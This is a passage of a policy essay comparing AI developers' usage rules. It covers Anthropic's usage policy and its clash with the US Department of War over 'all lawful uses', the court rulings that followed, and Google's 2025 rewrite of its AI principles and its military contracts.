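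Anthropic waives the human review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval still needs review. This leaves staff more time for decisions that could hurt an applicant, and the insurer or the state pays for mistaken approvals. In the Canadian heating-grant example, by contrast, the software could refuse people with low enough scores on its own.

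The current version also has conditions for customers who connect Claude to machines that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time. The equipment itself or a separate controller must set the limits on speed, force or drug dose, so that they hold even if Claude gives a bad instruction.

Anthropic monitors how people use Claude and can warn users or slow, suspend or end their access. Automatic safeguards also block some answers in real time. Because these safeguards can hinder legitimate work, people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to have them adjusted.

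### Thirty policies in 2024, and what has changed

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers. He read them line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one policy prohibited, and marked which policies named each use.

| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
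| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Anthropic named the most prohibited uses (69), OpenAI named 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named 6. These counts are a poor measure of strictness because all 30 developers also ban illegal uses in general, so a developer that didn't mention child abuse still prohibited it. But a general ban on illegal uses doesn't cover the many lawful uses of weapons and surveillance. Anthropic was therefore in a minority on both subjects well before the later dispute over them began.

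Klyman also found that developers decide alone what is acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce their rules. A published policy gives the result of an assessment without the reasoning. Anthropic's policy bans predictive policing, for example, but doesn't list the benefits and harms the company weighed.

Differences between policies also complicate enforcement for companies that resell several developers' models. Amazon's cloud business sold models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules.

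Anthropic now revises its policy about once a year. The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026 and drew on misuse the company had observed, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic combined its rules against this, which were scattered across several sections, into one section on deceptive campaigns. That section also forbids planting misleading websites to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

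Many of the observations come from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, whose findings appear in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The team investigates operations such as a network of fake dating apps or a system for monitoring dissidents, shuts down the accounts, and uses what it learns to improve the safeguards. These investigations show how the written rules relate to what people actually do, which a workshop can't. But the team publishes its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic misses.

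Some of the changes loosened the rules. In 2024 Anthropic was one of the nine developers that banned political content. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, and that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

Another change seems to have closed a gap in the high-risk requirements. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited them to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so an employer that used Claude internally to rank job applicants might have argued that the requirements didn't apply. They now cover anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and ranking applicants is a listed example.

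### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic has made contractual exceptions for selected government agencies since 2024. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, lists what the company considers:

- whether its models suit the proposed use
- the agency's legal powers
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
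- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Most of these concern the customer more than the model, so the same task could be acceptable for an agency accountable to a parliament but not for one without oversight. Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a permitted exception. It said that its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons would remain.

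The military's terms apparently allowed more than the published exceptions did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account, in which Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". A reader of the exceptions page would have thought that every use in weapons was still prohibited. Klyman had suggested that developers that publicly ban weapons uses might negotiate private contracts with weapons makers. If the most important terms are in unpublished contracts, the public policy is an unreliable guide to what a developer allows.

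### The demand for all lawful uses

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. The company refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, a legal category that lets the department exclude a product from its systems. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

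The department and its supporters argue roughly as follows:

1. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the military may do.
2. A company that adds limits of its own takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Its limits might also stop a lawful operation at a critical moment.
4. The department should therefore buy only AI that it may use for every lawful purpose.

Anthropic's argument starts from the seller's side:

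1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms.
2. The law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with data about Americans.
3. Current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.
4. Anthropic should therefore refuse both uses, even where they are lawful.

The two conclusions are compatible, since Anthropic can refuse to sell and the government can refuse to buy. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit on similar grounds, arguing that a government that dislikes a company's limits can use another product but can't try to destroy the company. The case went to court because the government did much more than end a contract.

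According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Trump said he would never let Anthropic "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". A supplier that declines one use isn't dictating anything if the military can easily buy a substitute, but it comes closer to doing so if the military depends on its product. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models to work on classified networks, and the Internet Governance Project says that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after Trump's order. That dependence makes the department's worry about a supplier's power more reasonable, but it also makes it harder to believe that Claude was too dangerous to keep using.

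A department spokesman said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Some mass surveillance is legal, however, because the government can buy location data, browsing histories and financial records from private companies. It used to struggle to analyse so much material, but AI can combine it into detailed profiles of individuals. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic asked for a clause prohibiting the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the department refused.

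A promise to obey the law doesn't cover all of society's values. But voters can replace lawmakers, and they have no say in Anthropic's contracts. Ideally, Congress would decide whether the military may profile Americans from purchased data. Until it does, "all lawful uses" lets the department benefit from a gap in the law that lawmakers may never have intended, while Anthropic's clause would have let a company fill that gap.

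Anthropic gives different reasons for its two limits. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology wouldn't change. It objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considers current models too unreliable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and said that even fully autonomous ones might be critical for national defence. He offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

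Tests could in principle settle an objection of this kind. Anthropic could have named the error rate, conditions and human oversight it would accept, then reassessed the use as its models improved. Without such a threshold, the department couldn't know when, or whether, the limit would end.

The spokesman also said that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they had no actual weapon to disagree about, and Wittes suspects that this part of the dispute was largely hypothetical. Even so, humans with a formal role may have little control in practice. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour, for example, is involved only formally. People who work with an automated system also tend to defer to it over time, and the Internet Governance Project argues that loose terms of use make this more likely.

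**Whether a supplier's limits endanger operations.** The department feared that Claude might stop working during a mission. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. The fear has some basis, because Anthropic's general policy provides for automatic blocks and suspended accounts.

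But a contract clause can't shut down a model by itself. Someone has to enforce it, and the contract can specify how. Anthropic could have kept both limits while promising never to cut off access during an operation, to give several months' notice before ending the service, and to let the department test every automatic block in advance. These promises would have removed most of the danger of a sudden shutdown, though they wouldn't have satisfied someone who objects to a company having any say.

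### Supporters who want clearer limits

Wittes calls Anthropic's position righteous but not particularly clear. "Mass surveillance" isn't a term in American surveillance law. Lawful examples of it would include filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and comparing their faces with pictures of known terrorists, or photographing traffic from aircraft. Because the department had already limited itself to lawful uses, Anthropic must have wanted to forbid some lawful surveillance, but it hadn't said which. Microsoft also left the term undefined when it applied its own rule to the Israeli military.

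The term "lethal autonomous warfare" has similar problems. Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A system that shoots down drones or missiles is aimed at machines, but the falling debris regularly kills people, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would object to such a system.

Wittes proposes a rule that would cover only the covert collection of bulk data on Americans, not the later analysis of data, but would extend beyond communications to satellite images and other records. This would avoid banning studies of disease or the economy. However, AI has made analysis much easier, and the department could buy location data without Claude's help and then have Claude analyse it, which is what the Internet Governance Project fears.

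A more precise clause, invented here as an example, might say that nobody may use Claude to combine purchased location, browsing or financial records into a profile of a person in the United States without court approval. An auditor with a security clearance could check compliance against a log of requests. The department might still have refused the clause, but both sides would have known what they disagreed about.

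### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California. The other concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction over such challenges. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

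| | California | D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting |
| Was the designation retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Was there enough evidence of a risk? | No | Yes |
| Result | Anthropic won on all but one claim | The exclusion of Claude stands |

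In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in the negotiations. The government's actions included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin called the record meant to justify these actions "slim". She struck down the designation and blocked both that ban and Trump's order to all federal agencies.

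The D.C. Circuit said that national security questions called for more deference to the department. Its decision depended heavily on how to read the 2018 Act, as the trade association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and that the Act applies to a supplier's conduct whatever its motive.

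Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority considered this risk a good enough reason to exclude Claude, whatever Anthropic's motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that the Act targets deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable. Her reading arguably fits the surrounding words better, since sabotage and malice both imply bad intent. The majority's practical point is still fair, because a model that fails in combat is just as dangerous if the supplier meant well. But Anthropic had written its limits into a contract, so the department could have planned around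 them, which it can't do with hidden sabotage.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit doesn't hear appeals from California. Under the two rulings, the department may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when contractors build Claude into them, but it may not bar contractors from all other business with Anthropic. The different laws don't fully explain the different outcomes, because both courts considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views and reached opposite conclusions about the same events.

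On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

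### OpenAI and the position of other suppliers

OpenAI made room for military customers by changing its public usage policy for everyone, while Anthropic kept its public rules and made exceptions in private contracts. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. It kept a ban on weapons, which Klyman still found in the policy that spring. OpenAI's change was easier for outsiders to see, but Anthropic's exceptions for government customers didn't loosen the rules for anyone else.

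OpenAI later accepted terms with the department too. Wittes's point about redundancy is a useful test for any such agreement, because a clause that bans only unlawful surveillance does not narrow "all lawful uses". To limit the department as Anthropic wanted, a clause would have to forbid something lawful, such as profiling Americans from purchased data, and specify who decides when the company and the department disagree about what it covers.

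The Internet Governance Project warns that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that holds to its limits. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, such a company also risks losing its contract and being excluded from defence systems. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. A cautious supplier could respond by writing fewer limits into its contracts, or by turning down military work before the military comes to depend on its product.

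## Google's rewritten AI principles

Google accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused. Its 2018 AI principles might have prevented this, because they listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons. But Google had already replaced those principles in February 2025 with a shorter text that has no such list. The new text applies a general test that the likely benefits of a use should substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

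### Project Maven and the four exclusions

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google was a partner. Fortune (2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting work. According to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018, and some resigned the next month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures.

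Google decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on 7 June 2018, only days after the company had confirmed that decision, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported. Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
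2. Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant or used to injure people or to help directly in injuring them.
3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons clause comes closest to a fixed prohibition. The clause on overall harm is a weighing test, and the other two rely on outside norms that Google didn't specify. A PDF version of Google's *AI Principles* warns that the list of exclusions "may evolve" as the company's experience deepens. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, by the human rights scholars Mcgregor and Ng (2018), calls for stronger protection for human rights.

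### How Google reviewed products and deals

According to Google's summary of the process, any team at the company could ask for a review under the principles. Reviewers estimated the scale of the benefits and harms, consulted specialists in subjects such as privacy and fairness, and treated earlier decisions as precedents. Then they decided whether Google should pursue the application. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products.

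Google Cloud had two review processes of its own, one for products and one for early-stage deals. The committees consisted of engineers, managers and social scientists, according to Fortune (2022). The deal reviews covered projects that Google would develop with a particular customer. They apparently did not cover customers who bought a standard product and put it to a new use, though the Israeli military's storage on Microsoft's cloud shows how important such a use can be.

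One unusually well-documented decision concerns a service Google wanted to sell that finds celebrities in films and other video, frame by frame. Google commissioned BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, to assess the idea. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee explain in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that BSR did this while the product was still in development, when changes are easiest to make.

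The product that Google launched in 2019 was only for media and entertainment companies, and it compared faces only with a database of celebrity images that Google had licensed. It let a studio find every scene with a certain actor without giving police a way to identify the people at a demonstration. A state broadcaster might still misuse it, for example by searching its archive for a famous actor who had criticised the government.

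The assessment probably didn't produce all of these limits. BSR's executive summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment*, describes a brief that already concerned the media industry and a licensed database. Google says only, in *Respecting rights*, that the assessment "helped inform and strengthen" its approach. Still, BSR published its recommendations alongside what Google did about them, so outsiders could compare the two.

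### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same test |
| Bias | Avoid unjust impacts, especially those related to race, gender, income and other listed characteristics | Avoid unfair bias (no list) |
| Safety | Cautious design, testing, and monitoring in appropriate cases | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards |
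| Accountability | Human control, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | Promote privacy and security |
| Science | High standards of scientific excellence | Rigorous scientific method and open inquiry |
| Judging likely uses | Four factors, including closeness to a harmful use and whether Google builds a custom solution | No equivalent |
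| Weapons | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Purposes that contravene them excluded | Oversight should align with them |

The weighing test in the new version of Google's *AI Principles* was already in the 2018 version, but there it applied only to uses that had passed the exclusions. It now applies to all uses. Turner reports in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". His claim is roughly true of the weighing test but false of the exclusions.

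The less well-known deletions could affect more people. In the 2018 text, Google promised explanations and appeals, which people could cite if one of its systems judged them unfairly. In the new text, it promises "feedback mechanisms", which could mean as little as a thumbs-down button.

### Image analysis for military targeting

Suppose that a military wants software that recognises people and vehicles in drone footage. The answer depends on what happens to the results.

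| Use | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Finding survivors at sea | Allowed, since Google named search and rescue | Almost certainly allowed |
| Sorting footage for analysts, who sometimes pass their findings to a targeting team | Uncertain, because sorting may or may not "directly facilitate" injury | Depends on the weighing |
| Choosing people to attack | Refused | Depends on the weighing |
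| Selling a general model that the military may use for any of these | Uncertain, because injury is not the model's main purpose but may be the purpose of one installation | Depends on the weighing, with the actual use unknown |

The clearest change is in the third row, where a refusal becomes an open question. That question is harder to answer than it looks, as an invented example shows. A military makes 100 air strikes a month, and analysts pick the wrong target in 5% of them. Software cuts the error rate to 3%, but it is so fast that the military now makes 300 strikes a month. The error rate falls by 40%, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 5 to 9 a month.

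An assessor would approve the software if they counted errors per strike, but might refuse it if they counted people wrongly killed. Whether the 196 additional strikes a month on the intended targets are a benefit depends on the war and on who is judging it, and the phrase "substantially outweigh" doesn't settle that. Google would also need figures that a military at war is unlikely to share.

A fixed prohibition avoids all this, but it can lead to the wrong decision. If the number of strikes stayed at 100, the software would prevent two wrong strikes a month, but the 2018 text would still have required Google to refuse it. Prohibitions also need interpretation. A salesperson could have argued that software for analysts only helps people to look at pictures, and reviewers would have had to decide whether it "directly" facilitated injury.

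The 2018 principles might therefore not have stopped Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon. Google had already sold cloud and AI services to Israel under the Nimbus contract while those principles were in force. But a reviewer could have used the weapons clause to insist on a contract term that excluded targeting. Under the 2025 text, a reviewer who wants such a term has to win an argument about benefits and risks.

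### Google's reasons and the objections

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the change on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, they wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They pointed to common frameworks from the G7, ISO and democratic governments. They also wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

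Google didn't mention that it had removed the list of exclusions from its AI principles. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, noticed the omission, as did much of the press. Google did add a note to its 2018 announcement pointing to the new version, so anyone who compared the texts could find the difference.

These reasons support some of the deletions better than others. If democracies need better weapons than their rivals, a company that wants to help them has a reason to reconsider a ban on weapons. The same argument doesn't explain why Google dropped its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since Manyika and Hassabis say that freedom and respect for human rights should guide democracies. The common frameworks don't require such a ban, because ISO/IEC 42005 leaves the choice of values to the organisation and NIST's framework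 is voluntary.

The timing also made people suspicious. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language, and Senator Markey's office also called the new wording vague. Critics will find it harder to show that Google has broken the new principles, because they would have to prove that the company's estimate of benefits and risks was unreasonable, usually without seeing the estimate.

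### Military work since the change

In July 2025, five months after the rewrite, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, on these deals. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the military. So Google was helping to develop military tools as well as selling access to a finished product.

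Google did turn down some work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. According to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially said it lacked the resources. A spokesperson also said it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

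This is the best evidence that Google's reviews still have some force without the exclusions. But Google didn't give ethics as the reason, so nobody outside the company can tell which principle the decision was based on or cite the case when a similar contract comes up.

On 27 April 2026, Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks. The department may use Gemini there for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that such networks carry sensitive work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* lists three terms:

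- The military should not use the model to monitor the US population in bulk, or in autonomous weapons, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to change the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The first term covers the same subjects as Anthropic's two limits, but it allows both uses if the oversight is appropriate. Since Google has no veto, the department would in practice decide what is appropriate. The terms also make Google's own weighing test hard to apply, because the company can't normally see what the military does with Gemini on a classified network. It can weigh the contract as a whole but not the individual uses.

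Google defended the agreement as support for national security, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal, where Gemini was already available.

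About 600 employees had signed a letter against the classified deal, far fewer than the 4,000 who opposed Maven, and this time management didn't give way. It may have held firm because refusing the Maven work had achieved little for anyone outside Google. Palantir took over that work, and Tom's Hardware says the programme has since grown to $13 billion.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, never gave him an answer. Turner left on 9 June. In October, the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she didn't want to help build technology that made it easier to escalate the brutality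 of war. Both accounts come from people who lost the argument, and Google's policy staff may have had reasons Turner never heard.

Turner also recalls that, by Hassabis's own account, the agreement under which DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 ruled out military use of its technology. Hassabis later preferred to rely on trust and having a say in decisions. He stepped aside as DeepMind's chief in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Whatever his influence on such decisions, a safeguard that consists of one person's judgement can end when that person changes jobs.

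### What Google reviews now

Google's latest report on responsible AI, *Progress Report* (2026), describes reviews before each launch. A forum at DeepMind approves new models, and experts and other forums review the applications Google builds with them. After launch, staff and automated systems look for misuse of consumer products. A council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of more general AI.

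Google also tests its most capable models against fixed thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could cause severe harm, for instance by manipulating people on a large scale, unless Google adds safeguards. So the company still sets some limits in advance, but they are based on what a model can do, and the tests don't show whether a particular customer should have the model.

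The report covers launches in some detail but doesn't describe how Google reviews military contracts. The ethics review of the drone contest suggests that Google still reviews such contracts in some form. Readers can't find out who the reviewers are, whether they considered the classified deal, or what they concluded.

### Adaptation or convenience

There is a good case for letting an organisation revise its values. Google wrote its weapons clause after a dispute over one contract, years before anyone could buy a model like Gemini, so the clause may be too broad. But Google had already decided to leave Maven when it published the principles in 2018, so it could be accused of fitting the original principles, as well as the revised ones, to a decision.

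The case against removing the exclusions is that a commitment is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. If a company drops a promise as soon as a valuable contract conflicts with it, employees and customers would have been no worse off without the promise. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023, when the exclusions were still in force, and someone in her position might reasonably have counted on them. Turner adds that each broken pledge makes the next one less credible.

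Nobody outside Google can observe its motives, but it would help to distinguish the two explanations if we knew whether Google had made its reasons public before the change. Google had warned that the list might evolve, and it wrote about an emerging international framework for AI in its progress update for 2023. But it doesn't seem to have argued publicly that the exclusions were a mistake, either before it removed them or at the time.

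Google hired human rights experts to assess a tool for finding actors in films. Manyika and Hassabis mention expertise that Google shared with other AI companies, but they don't mention consulting rights groups, employees or military lawyers about removing the ban on weapons. Those people might have suggested a narrower change, such as an exception for systems that shoot down missiles.

A company that has honestly changed its mind should apply the new standard to its existing contracts and end any that fail, as well as take on work it used to refuse. Microsoft did something like this when it withdrew emotion inference from existing customers. It lost business as a result, which makes its reasons easier to believe. Google's revision instead made new business possible, and Google hasn't announced a similar review of its old contracts.

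On this evidence, Google seems more likely to have rewritten its principles to fit work it wanted than because it had reconsidered its view of weapons and surveillance. The drone decision is evidence against this, and Google may well be sincere in its geopolitical argument. But in an honest revision, Google would probably have named the clauses it deleted and given a reason for each.

Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve. If taken too far, these would also make bad rules permanent. A company could instead promise to publish any loosening of its principles, with reasons, a year before it signs a contract that the old text would have forbidden. It could still change its mind, but not for the sake of a deal already on offer. Under that rule, Google could have signed the classified April 2026 agreement. But under its July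 2025 contract, it would have had to wait another seven months before taking on any "warfighting" work that the weapons clause would have excluded.
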